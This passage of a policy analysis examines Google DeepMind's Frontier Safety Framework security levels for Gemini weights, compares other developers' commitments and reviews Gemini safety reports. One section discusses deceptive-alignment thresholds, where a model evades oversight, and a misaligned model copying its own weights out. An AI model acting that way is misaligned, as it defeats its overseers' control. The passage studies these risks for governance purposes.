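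A higher death toll has the same effect as a higher chance of spread. At 10,000 expected deaths, SL3 is worth its cost once the chance of spread passes 0.7 per cent. Since Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, the main disagreement is over the chance of spread, and Google gave no estimate of it in either version. Nor did it argue that the chance is low, though it could do so on the grounds that a seller of stolen weights risks exposure and a buyer still needs expensive hardware or a cloud provider that does not scrutinise its customers.

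Later events support those who wanted more than SL2. In April 2026, Google raised its recommendation for CBRN, cyber and manipulation to Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the change because people in the field increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. Google DeepMind kept its 2025 reasons almost word for word, including the claim that those who gain most are unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat to the weights. Since it gave essentially the same reasons for both levels, they cannot show which level was right.

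There is also a practical argument for starting with SL2. RAND generally advises organisations to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before investing in the next, since cost and effort rise steeply. A company with gaps at SL2 may gain more from closing them than from adopting an advanced SL3 measure. RAND makes an exception for companies that must climb several levels within a few years, which may need to begin the slowest work early, alongside the basics.

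### Cyber: states may want the model, and criminals could use it

Google DeepMind reasoned differently about cyberattacks. In version 3.0, it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks. It still recommends SL2, which is not meant to stop a state, so it in effect accepts that the most capable interested party could probably take the weights. Google argues that defenders could then automate their own work and society could adapt, so it considers higher security, which would hinder innovation, "likely not warranted".

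The appeal to defence has some force, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who has the source code and the authority to fix it. A single fix can protect millions of machines, whereas no comparable update can protect people from biological weapons. Everything else being equal, this difference supports a lower level for cyber than for CBRN.

However, many organisations are slow to install fixes, so they gain little from a model that can write them quickly. RAND describes SamSam, a ransomware campaign of 2015 to 2018 that relied on flaws identified between 2010 and 2012 and had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. It also cites automated scans from around 2024 that found known flaws or other security problems on about 40 per cent of websites.

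Google also expects society to adapt "as a response to exfiltration", which requires someone to notice the theft. RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. Defenders might still improve because they expect thefts, but they could not respond to a theft that nobody had detected.

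Google's reasoning leaves out organised crime. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that a model at its high-impact cyber threshold could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" to attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure. Criminal hacking groups fit this description. They have the skill to beat SL2 and an obvious use for the model, so the group that steals the weights could also be the one that uses them. The argument that supports SL2 for CBRN therefore fails for cyber, even if the thieves don't pass the weights on.

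A stolen model with dangerous cyber capabilities might also help the thieves steal the next one. RAND rated attackers by what they could do in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. If a model lets a lone professional hacker do what a cybercrime syndicate can, SL2 will stop fewer of the people who try to steal the next model.

Google's other consideration is innovation, because stronger security can slow researchers down, and a slower developer may also be slower to produce defensive tools. Google did not estimate the effect on innovation in either version, and RAND's experts did not agree on one. Some thought that limits on how fast data can leave systems holding the weights were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND suggests that secure interfaces can reduce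 much of the conflict between security and productivity. The innovation argument is stronger against SL4 than against SL3, since RAND says SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of convenience and efficiency, but Google used it to rule out every level above SL2.

### Harmful manipulation: slow harm and social defences

Google added this threshold in September and called it exploratory. It recommended SL2 because it expected the harm to develop relatively slowly and thought society had workable defences against large-scale misuse. Google did not discuss who might steal the model, although a state that already runs influence campaigns is an obvious candidate.

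A thief who wants to use the weights to manipulate people at scale still needs a way to reach them, such as accounts, websites or a popular chatbot, and other companies can detect and remove many of these. This is probably the best argument for a moderate level, and it is more specific than Google's appeal to "social defenses". The press article *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI* says this appeal "might assume too much of people".

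Slowness gives a government or platform time to react, but it can also hide the cause, since a gradual change in beliefs is harder to trace to a model than a power cut is. There is so little research on the subject that SL2 looks more like a provisional choice than a finding.

### Acceleration of AI research: what a thief gets with the weights

Google had two reasons to recommend more security for models that speed up AI research. A thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones, including models with the dangerous capabilities in the other rows of the table. Theft might also do lasting damage to society's ability to govern AI. The company said in its February announcement that uncontrolled proliferation of these capabilities could make it much harder for society to adapt to the pace of AI development.

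In September, Google DeepMind added a reason not to go above SL3. It expected the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which makes the weights less important. A research model at Google works with internal code, experiment tools, large data centres and people who know which results to trust. Someone who stole only the weights would lack all of these.

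Google's discount is smallest for the thieves who could do most with the model. Google's point holds for a criminal gang with a few rented chips, which could not turn the weights into a research programme. But a rival AI company or a state-backed laboratory may already have the chips, the tools and several hundred researchers, and the weights could be the main thing it lacks. Its workflows might suit the stolen model less well, but it could adapt them, perhaps with the model's help.

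The other parts of the system may also be easier to steal. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks of know-how through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Protections at the third of the report's insight levels include formal data classification, an insider threat programme and network segmentation. If the value lies in the whole system, a developer has reason to protect more of it. Google used this point to argue against stronger protection of one part, and its recommended levels cover only weights.

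SL3 fits some of the likely thieves, since an industrial espionage group and a disgruntled engineer who takes a model to a competitor both belong to OC3. States do not, although they are among the few organisations with enough computing power to exploit the model fully. Google's own account of the harm makes a good case for SL4 here. The case for SL3 is that it would block the routes to theft that take fewer resources, at an acceptable burden, and that a state would still need time to catch up.

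### Full automation of AI research: why not SL5?

Google DeepMind recommended "exceptional security" at the highest threshold, accepting the harm to innovation that it cited elsewhere as a reason against stronger security. It repeated its 2024 argument that such a model could soon lead its holder to far greater capabilities. Without an effective defence against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI, the result could be catastrophic.

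Google did not repeat its point about workflows here. This is defensible, because a model that can do all the work of a research team depends less on the people and routines around it, so more of the value would be in the weights.

The reasoning seems to call for SL5 rather than SL4. SL4 does not cover the top-priority operations of leading states, and a state that learned of a model able to automate AI research would very likely make stealing it a top priority. Google did not explain why it chose the lower level. Feasibility is a likely reason, since RAND thought SL5 was still out of reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. A recommendation that no company could meet might have had little effect. If so, Google recommended the highest level it thought companies could reach, rather than the minimum that the danger calls for.

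For this row alone, Google added the condition that the whole industry must adopt SL4. It said in its February announcement that one developer's protections lose much of their social value if others do not match them. This is true when several companies have equally capable models, as Mowshowitz noted of the 2024 tiers, but much less so for the first company to automate its research, because until a rival catches up, a thief cannot steal an equally capable model from a less secure company.

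### Why the misalignment thresholds had no security level

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also defined two thresholds for deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of control. It reaches the second when Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google recommended no RAND level for either threshold. It proposed automated monitoring for the first and further research for the second.

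Google DeepMind said in version 3.0 that it did not specify security mitigations for misalignment because its approach was at an early stage and the section was "illustrative only". RAND's scale also fits misalignment poorly, because its levels are based on human attackers. Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar problem with the thresholds for AI research. It said that RAND had not designed its framework specifically for that case, but that nothing more useful was available.

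Theft protections still matter for a misaligned model, because it might try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Google noted in the same version that security mitigations also protect against this. A model that is good at evading oversight would be especially capable of such an attempt, yet Google left its recommended level blank. The draft SL5 standard treats such a model as an insider threat, and by that logic SL3 would be the natural minimum.

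Google's thresholds for AI research filled part of the gap. Flynn and colleagues wrote that models at those thresholds also pose misalignment risks, because they might act without direction and because developers are likely to build them into their own work. A stealthy model that had also accelerated AI research would therefore get a recommendation of SL3, but a model that was only stealthy would get none.

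In February 2025, Google DeepMind also removed its 2024 threshold for autonomy, which a model would have reached if it could run copies of itself on rented hardware. A footnote explained that the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. Google DeepMind considered SL2 adequate for misuse of this capability by people, but did not say what level would be adequate if the model made the copies on its own initiative.

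## 2025: recommendations, not commitments, and the exceptions to them

Google's 2025 tables pair each dangerous capability with a recommended security level, but they do not by themselves oblige Google to protect a Gemini model at that level. Any obligation has to come from the surrounding text, much of which Google rewrote between February and September 2025. In September, Google made the recommended level part of a test that its own models must pass, but it also allowed several other ways to pass.

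### The wording in February and in September

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February) | Version 3.0 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Google addresses | "recommendations for the industry collectively" | Measures "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" |
| Whether Google will follow its own protocols | "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones | No such condition |
| Value of the levels if only some developers apply them | "of limited social utility" | "of limited social utility" |
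| When Google may adjust a level | For example, if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | For example, if similar models are publicly available with weaker security |
| What the level has to do with decisions about a Google model | Nothing stated | Reaching it is one way to pass the acceptance test |
| What happens if protections are not ready | The response plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold |

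In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its adoption of the framework's protocols conditional on other organisations adopting similar ones. The condition covered every protocol, including the tests and the deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind did not specify which organisations had to act, how similar their protocols had to be, or who would judge, so a rival that wanted to secure its cooperation could not have known what to do.

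In September, Google DeepMind deleted the condition that its conduct may depend on other developers, along with the phrase about recommendations for the industry. It also began calling its protocols its "approach" instead of a "recommended approach". All three edits make the document read more like a policy that Google follows. But the levels in the tables are still "recommended", and Google still describes them as the minimum that the field should apply. It also still claims that they will be effective only if the entire field applies them, which is the reason its conduct might depend on other developers. Flynn and colleagues did not mention these edits when they announced the new version.

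The change to the grounds for adjusting a level has drawn less attention than it deserves. In February, Google's example was a model no more capable than others that were already widely available and had done no demonstrable harm, which suggests the capability is less dangerous than Google had feared. In September, its example was a model no more capable than others with weaker security, because better protection would bring little extra benefit. That could apply even if the other models are as dangerous as Google feared, since their developers may simply be careless.

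The September example also treats published weights and poorly guarded weights as the same situation. If another company has published the weights of an equally capable model, thieves don't need to steal Google's. If the other company only sells access to its model and guards the weights badly, the model is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense, but nobody outside the company has the weights yet. Until someone steals them, protecting Google's weights still keeps the capability away from anyone who could have stolen it from Google.

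Both versions also state that Google's overall security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baselines. That may well be true, but the statement does not commit Google to always meeting them.

### What became of the hold

In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" put work on hold or add further protocols if its mitigations were not ready in time. In February 2025 it changed "would" to "may", so that a response plan might include a hold if readily available mitigations were insufficient. In the September version it removed that sentence but kept the next one, which allows for extra capability tests when a model is still far from a threshold.

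For deployment, Google replaced it with a firmer requirement. It releases a model that has reached a CCL only after an internal body has approved a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But the safety case covers deployment mitigations, and Google doesn't require anyone to write and defend a similar argument that a particular model's weights are secure enough. For security, it says only that its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments, and that it keeps improving the infrastructure in response.

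Google also became vaguer about who decides. In February it named three internal councils that might review a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but in September it referred to "the appropriate governance function".

### The acceptance test

Version 3.0 has a set of "risk acceptance criteria" instead of a hold. A model that has reached no CCL passes automatically. For a model that has reached a CCL for misuse or AI research, Google lists one condition about deployment mitigations and another about security.

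The deployment condition applies only when Google releases the model or, for AI research, uses it internally on a large scale. The security condition has no such limit and also covers "further development", so the security of the weights is the only condition on Google's list for a model still in training. This is an advance on version 2.0, in which Google recommended levels but did not connect them to any decision about whether to continue with a model.

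Google can meet the security condition in any of these ways:

- The weights have reached the recommended security level.
- Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google introduced both conditions with the words "if, for example", so they are only examples, and Google could accept a model on grounds it had not listed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind dropped "for example" from that sentence but kept the exceptions, and added "mitigations already in place" as another possible reason to find security adequate.

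Flynn and colleagues said the new version included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The framework does not require Google to publish these determinations, so they may be explicit only within the company. Google conceded that they would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### A model at the cyber threshold with weak security

Suppose Google finds in late 2025 that a Gemini model in training has reached the CCL for cyberattacks, for which it recommends SL2. The security team then discovers a full copy of the weights on a forgotten server that several dozen contractors can access with only a password, so their security is below SL2.

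The simplest response is to delete the copy, close the gap and confirm that the weights are at SL2, after which the model passes. Google set no deadline for this repair and did not say whether training must stop until it is done. An outsider would probably never know if the repair took six months and training continued throughout.

Google could also compare its security with its competitors', but it did not specify whether it has to match the best-protected comparable model, the average or the worst. Suppose two competitors have models that are equally good at hacking, one with security at about SL3 and the other at about SL1. If Google compares itself with the second, it can judge its own security adequate and change nothing. Google would also have to know how well its competitors protect their weights, and most of them describe this only in general terms. Outsiders would not see the comparison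 or the evidence for it.

The exception for open release works differently. Google might conclude that publishing the weights would help defenders more than attackers, because hospitals and small companies could then search their own networks for flaws without sending data to Google. Once the weights were public, there would be nothing left to steal. Outsiders could see the release and dispute Google's judgement, but they could not call the release a breach. Read literally, however, the exception requires Google only to judge that release would be beneficial, so Google could keep the model private and leave the server unprotected. Google probably did not intend this, but a few more words would have ruled it out.

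Finally, the word "otherwise" allows Google to judge its security adequate for any other reason it finds convincing. Google might argue, for example, that a better model will replace this one within two months, or that it watches the server closely enough to stop a theft in progress.

On the most demanding reading of the test, which ignores the words "for example", Google would break it only by continuing to work on the model while the weights were below SL2 and without having judged this adequate on any ground. To establish this, an outsider would need to know four things:

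- Google had concluded that the model was at the threshold. It might publish this.
- The weights were below SL2. This is hard to show even with access to the servers, because Google adopted RAND's goals and not its lists of measures.
- Work on the model continued. A later release would reveal this.
- Nobody at Google had judged the security adequate. This is the absence of an internal decision, and Google could make the decision on the day someone asked.

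Even a theft of the weights would not prove that Google had breached the framework. A state might have stolen them despite SL2 protections, which are not meant to stop states. If an amateur stole them, security was very probably below SL2, but Google might have found that acceptable on other grounds. Proof of a breach would have to come from inside Google, through an employee, a leaked document or an investigator with legal powers.

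The framework gives outsiders little other help. Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model at a CCL poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google has judged the model's security adequate, it can reasonably conclude that the risk is mitigated and that it has nothing to report. Google checks its adherence to the framework at least once a year, but the results go to its own governance bodies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member's review of the 2026 version, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement. The review noted that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

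### The case for acting together

Google has a serious argument for treating the levels as recommendations to a whole industry. In its February announcement, Google DeepMind called protecting weights a "collective-action problem", meaning everyone gains if all developers act, but one acting alone achieves much less. It said strong security takes time to build and asked developers to work towards common standards.

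To illustrate, suppose that four developers have equally dangerous models and that one theft does as much harm as several. The chances of theft are the invented ones from the CBRN example, 20 per cent at SL2 and 5 per cent at SL3.

| Kind of threat | All four at SL2 | Google alone moves to SL3 | All four move to SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thieves, each after one developer | 59% | 51% | 19% |
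| One thief, who picks the least protected developer | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The percentages are the chance of at least one theft. With separate thieves, Google's effort lowers the overall risk by about 8 percentage points, compared with 15 if Google were the only developer. With a single thief who targets the weakest security, Google's effort does not lower the overall risk.

The argument is stronger if security slows research. A developer that accepts heavy restrictions when its competitors do not may fall behind, leaving the most capable model with a company that has weaker protections. The careful developer's spending on security would then have made the world slightly less safe. A developer that believes it is more responsible than its rivals therefore has a reason to wait for them to accept similar restrictions, even if it doesn't care about profit.

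How far this excuses Google depends on whether thieves switch targets. Assume the same costs and expected death toll as in the example, with each developer that moves to SL3 paying the extra $100 million. If each developer faces a separate thief, a joint move to SL3 by all four is worthwhile once the chance of spread passes about 10 per cent, and a move by Google alone is worthwhile once it passes about 13 per cent. Waiting for the others makes sense for Google only between those two figures. If a single thief picks the weakest target, moving alone is never worthwhile for Google, but a joint move is worthwhile above about 27 per cent.

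Thieves differ in how easily they can switch to another developer. A crime syndicate that wants any model good at hacking can do so easily, but a disgruntled Google employee can't, because he has access only to Google's systems, and neither can an intruder who happened to find a way into Google's network. A state with a large budget may try to steal from every developer at once. The collective-action argument is therefore weakest for insiders, whom SL2 does not cover.

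The assumption that one theft does all the harm also favours Google. If four stolen copies went to four different gangs, each could attack different victims. Google's move to SL3 would then cut the expected number of harmful thefts from 0.8 to 0.65, regardless of its competitors' security. The first theft is more likely to do all the harm if the model then spreads quickly and widely, for instance because the thief posts it online.

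### A standard set by the weakest developer

Even if the collective-action argument is right that all developers should raise their security together, it does not justify the comparison with other developers in Google's acceptance test. That comparison allows Google to keep its security low when other developers' security is low.

Suppose all four developers adopted the same exception when three were at SL2 and the fourth, short of money, was at SL1. Any of the three could drop to SL1 and still pass by citing the fourth, which would give the other two a second example to cite. If all four were at SL1, each would pass because it matched the others, and the same would be true if none of them had any meaningful security. Nothing in the comparison would push the level back up, since a developer at the recommended level passes even if every competitor is far above it.

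A promise that depends on what others do can support cooperation, but only if it commits the promiser to act when they do. Google could have promised to adopt SL3 for dangerous cyber models within a year of two named competitors doing so, which would have given those competitors a reason to move first. The February version came closer to such an offer than the September one because it linked Google's conduct to that of others, but it did not say what Google would do if they acted.

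The test could also be read more strictly. Google wrote that its security should match or exceed that of "other models" with similar capabilities, which could mean all of them. Google would then have to match the best-protected comparable model, whose security might be above SL2. The exception would then hardly ever help a company that had missed the recommended level, so it is hard to see why Google would have included it.

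None of this shows that Google has relaxed its security or intends to. It has commercial reasons to protect the Gemini weights, and a company can hold itself to a higher standard than its published policy. The policy's weakness matters most when money is short or a competitor is about to overtake Google, since that is when a company is tempted to use an exception.

The comparison with other developers is reasonable when one of them has already published the weights of an equally capable model, because Google can then do little to stop people from getting the capability. Google could have limited the exception to that case. It could also have agreed to publish each comparison, without the technical details, so that other developers and governments could see how often it relied on them.

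### How other developers worded their promises in 2025

METR collected the safety policies of twelve developers in December 2025 and found conditions for halting development in eight, including Google's. It quoted Google's acceptance test as evidence. This reading is generous, because Google says when a model is acceptable but never says that it will stop work on one that isn't.

Several other developers did say when they would pause or stop development. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, wrote that further development of a model's capabilities "must be paused" if it could not achieve the necessary security level. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, but it promised protection against theft only as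 far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Anthropic made the most detailed promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Google published version 3.0 of its framework, describes the original 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model passes a certain capability level, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

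For models that needed ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers. METR quotes the list of attackers in scope, which includes organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. This list is close to the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Anthropic also had to plan audits, including independent tests by expert red teams, and share the findings with its management.

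If Anthropic had found a model at this level on the forgotten server, its chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy could have approved interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. The policy required these measures to give the same level of assurance as the full standard. If none did, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the standard was in place.

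An outsider could not have seen the server at Anthropic either, and the audit findings went to management. But Anthropic's wording made clear what would count as a breach. An employee who knew that the weights were still on the server six months later, with no interim measures, could have pointed to the sentence the company had violated. At Google, an employee in the same position would first have to find out whether anyone had judged the arrangement adequate.

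OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the version that METR quotes, OpenAI "will require" security practices for models with High capability, including threat modelling, access management, several layers of defence and audits. Unlike Google, OpenAI does not name a RAND level, so it is easier to check that a practice exists than to judge which attackers it would stop. For models with Critical capability, OpenAI wants safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified security controls that meet a Critical standard.

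OpenAI's commitment to halt is plainer than anything Google wrote in 2025, but it has gaps. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable controls, not until it has built them, though the requirement for safeguards during development should mean they are built too. The chief executive, or someone he designates, also makes the final decisions on deployment and may accept any remaining risk. Like Google, OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

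### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. GovAI lists RAND-level security among the mitigations affected by this change of view.

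This is essentially Google's argument, with the part about falling behind made explicit. But five months after Google deleted its phrase about recommendations for the industry, Anthropic adopted a policy that opens with a section of such recommendations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has that section, along with an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

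Anthropic made some of its own security unconditional and recommends a higher level to the whole industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of the company's models, and its security must now cover insider threats. For the industry, Anthropic recommends RAND SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Mowshowitz approves of both. Google's 2025 framework has only recommended levels, with exceptions that allow Google to go below them.

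Anthropic's rewrite supports both sides of the dispute about collective action. Anthropic had made one of the firmest promises in the industry and came to believe that it could not keep all of it alone, which suggests that Google was realistic to make no such promise. But a company with a firm promise has to withdraw it openly, so critics can see what changed and ask why. Google could apply weaker security to a Gemini model at a CCL without changing its framework.

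The rewrite may also affect Google more directly. Because Google can judge its own security by that of similar models, it can match a competitor that lowers its protections, but it doesn't have to match one that raises them. If Anthropic reached SL4 tomorrow, Google could still pass its test for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities at SL2, the level it recommended in 2025.

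## April 2025 to early 2026: what Google reported as Gemini neared the thresholds

Between spring 2025 and February 2026, Google published safety results for four Gemini models. All four crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and one, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, also crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google eventually concluded that none had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It named a RAND security level for the weights only once, when it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL.

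### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the first cyber alert

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune reported on 9 April, in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), that Google had still not published the card, which it had called "forthcoming" a week earlier. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, promising a separate report on dangerous capabilities. The 9 May update includes results of the tests under the framework.

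Google tested cyber capability with challenges in which the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. A new set of 50, drawn from real attacks, covered reconnaissance, writing hacking tools, using them, and staying undetected. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones, and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google concluded in the May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* that the model had passed the alert threshold for high-impact attacks but not the CCL. It thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the CCL, so it began to test more often and speed up its mitigations.

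The model reached no other alert threshold. On CBRN, it gave accurate and detailed technical answers but did not consistently help users get through the hardest steps. For AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning engineering problems that each take a person several hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, where a score of 1 matches a good human-written solution.

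RE-Bench measures how well a model could automate research. Google had no dedicated test for the lower threshold, acceleration of research, for which it recommended SL3. It argued that a model this far behind experts was unlikely to speed up much of the research process, and recorded its verdict as "likely no".

Google did not mention the security of the weights in the card. The only example it gave of a mitigation to prioritise was having the model refuse to answer dangerous prompts, but anyone who stole the weights could remove that refusal with further training.

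### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: possibly at the CBRN threshold

Deep Think, released in August 2025, works on several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google tested it in full because its abilities differed so much from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) puts Deep Think above the alert threshold for CBRN and leaves open whether it had reached the CCL.

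The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. They worked through attack scenarios with the model as a poorly resourced attacker might, then estimated how much it would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model helped substantially more than web search with some parts of an attack. Interim results from independent testers were more mixed. They found that the model's answers were specific and sometimes usable, but contained mistakes that only an expert would catch.

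Deep Think solved 17 of the medium cyber challenges but still only 4 of the hard ones, so it stayed between the alert threshold and the CCL for cyber. It averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, below the alert threshold for AI research.

Google released the model with extra deployment mitigations: measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring by software and human reviewers, and bans for abusive accounts. It argued that building a CBRN weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives Google many chances to notice, and that it could update its defences quickly if a new kind of misuse appeared. These arguments apply only when people use the model through Google, not when someone runs a stolen copy.

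The card addresses theft in one sentence, in which Google wrote that its security mitigations for models "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", the level it said its framework "required" for the CBRN threshold.

The word "required" is stronger than the framework's language, which only recommended SL2. Perhaps the people preparing the release treated the recommendation as binding or chose the word loosely. "Aligned with" could mean that the company had installed everything on RAND's SL2 list or only that it believed it met the SL2 goal. The company named no measure, outside assessor or date. "Already" suggests that SL2 was in place before the CBRN finding, but it doesn't show whether SL2 was in place in March, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert.

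Google's Responsibility and Safety Council also reviewed an internal safety case for the release. According to the card's summary, the case rested on the deployment mitigations and attempts to defeat them. Google did not mention the security of the weights in that summary, so it is unclear whether the council examined the SL2 claim.

### How outsiders judged the SL2 claim

Two commentators discussed the sentence, and neither thought SL2 was enough. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that Google did not justify the claim but calls it "totally credible". The post argues that SL3 was appropriate for the models of that time because criminals could steal the weights and then publish them or otherwise let them spread. Google's argument for SL2 does not address this possibility.

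The post also compares Google with three other developers that had said their latest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups, but excluded many insiders. The author finds this exclusion dubious, since many outside attackers can take over an insider's account. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk but did not say which attackers it had in mind. xAI claimed its security would stop a motivated non-state actor, which the author considers very implausible. Google's claim was modest and easy to believe, but the security it described fell short of the author's standard.

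In *AI #128*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise called SL2 "insufficient" but gave no reason. He wrote as if SL2 described all of Google's new CBRN mitigations, although Google applied it only to model security. He also objected that Google had released Deep Think before it finished testing for deceptive alignment, and he wanted a firm rule that assessments be finished before release. The same objection applies to CBRN, because Google released the model while still deciding whether the model had reached the CCL.

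Press coverage focused on the capability finding. The Decoder wrote in *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and might have reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google was in fact sure that the model had reached the alert threshold, but unsure whether it had reached the critical one.

The critics' case against SL2 is weaker in hindsight, because Google later decided that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN threshold. AI Lab Watch itself expected that leaking current models to extremists would raise biological risk only "somewhat", and thought nearly all the danger would come from later models. But in August Google had to choose a level of protection before it knew the result of the assessment.

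### Gemini 3 Pro: a higher cyber score and a lower CBRN alarm

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the fullest of the four documents, was published in November, two months after version 3.0 of the framework. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges. It used an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them without it. The report lists 6 of the 12 as solved by the Gemini 2.5 models, while the earlier documents listed 4. Google varied the number of attempts between models and reports, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that someone who stole a model could, with repeated attempts, get more out of it than a first round of tests shows.

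Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a whole multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. On that basis, Google placed the model above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although Deep Think had. It was not obviously less capable, scoring significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. But under version 3.0 Google now assessed how much additional harm to expect in the real world, and its experts found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. Google also considered early results of a randomised laboratory trial by an outside company, Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with the help of language models,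 including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone.

This approach is preferable in that answering exam questions is a poor guide to whether a novice can do delicate laboratory work. But the change also removed the only case in which Google had said a particular security level applied. The report states that later analysis "confirmed" that Deep Think had not met the CBRN threshold, but it does not describe the analysis.

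For AI research, Google reported scores substantially below its alert threshold. It reasoned that a model that did badly on RE-Bench's narrow tasks was unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole.

The report has a section on security, unlike the earlier cards. Google wrote that it had put "robust cybersecurity measures" in place to protect the model's parameters from unauthorised access, release and theft. It listed seven:

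- identity and access management
- physical security
- red teaming
- endpoint security, meaning protection of laptops and other devices
- infrastructure hardening
- a reward programme for people who report software flaws
- threat detection and response

Google did not name a RAND level here. Most of the list resembles Google's description of SL2 in version 3.0, but hardened infrastructure appears in its description of SL3. The list is general enough that a bank or an airline could publish much the same one, and it omits how many people can copy the weights and how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Google added that it has several tiers of security and matches them to the level of risk, but it did not specify which tier Gemini 3 Pro was in.

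Google could have repeated the SL2 claim, and nothing in the report suggests that it had lowered its protections since August. But Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, so the model passed the acceptance test in version 3.0 regardless of how secure its weights were.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro: close to the edge of the old tests

In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card, published in February 2026, Google DeepMind reported another increase in cyber capability. The model was again above the alert threshold and below the CCL, but this time Google gave no scores. Deep Think mode, which lets the model think for longer, did not improve its hacking ability.

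Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, though Google sounded more worried about it than about Gemini 3 Pro. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro as "accurate and occasionally actionable", but said Gemini 3.1 Pro could be "highly accurate and actionable". It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to give new or sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages.

The RE-Bench average rose to 1.27, from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google still placed the average below its alert threshold for AI research, but it did not give the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much room is left. The argument from November was that a model which does badly on these tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress. That argument is hard to apply to a model that beats the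 reference solution on average.

Google made no separate statement about the security of the Gemini 3.1 Pro weights. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for the model's mitigations.

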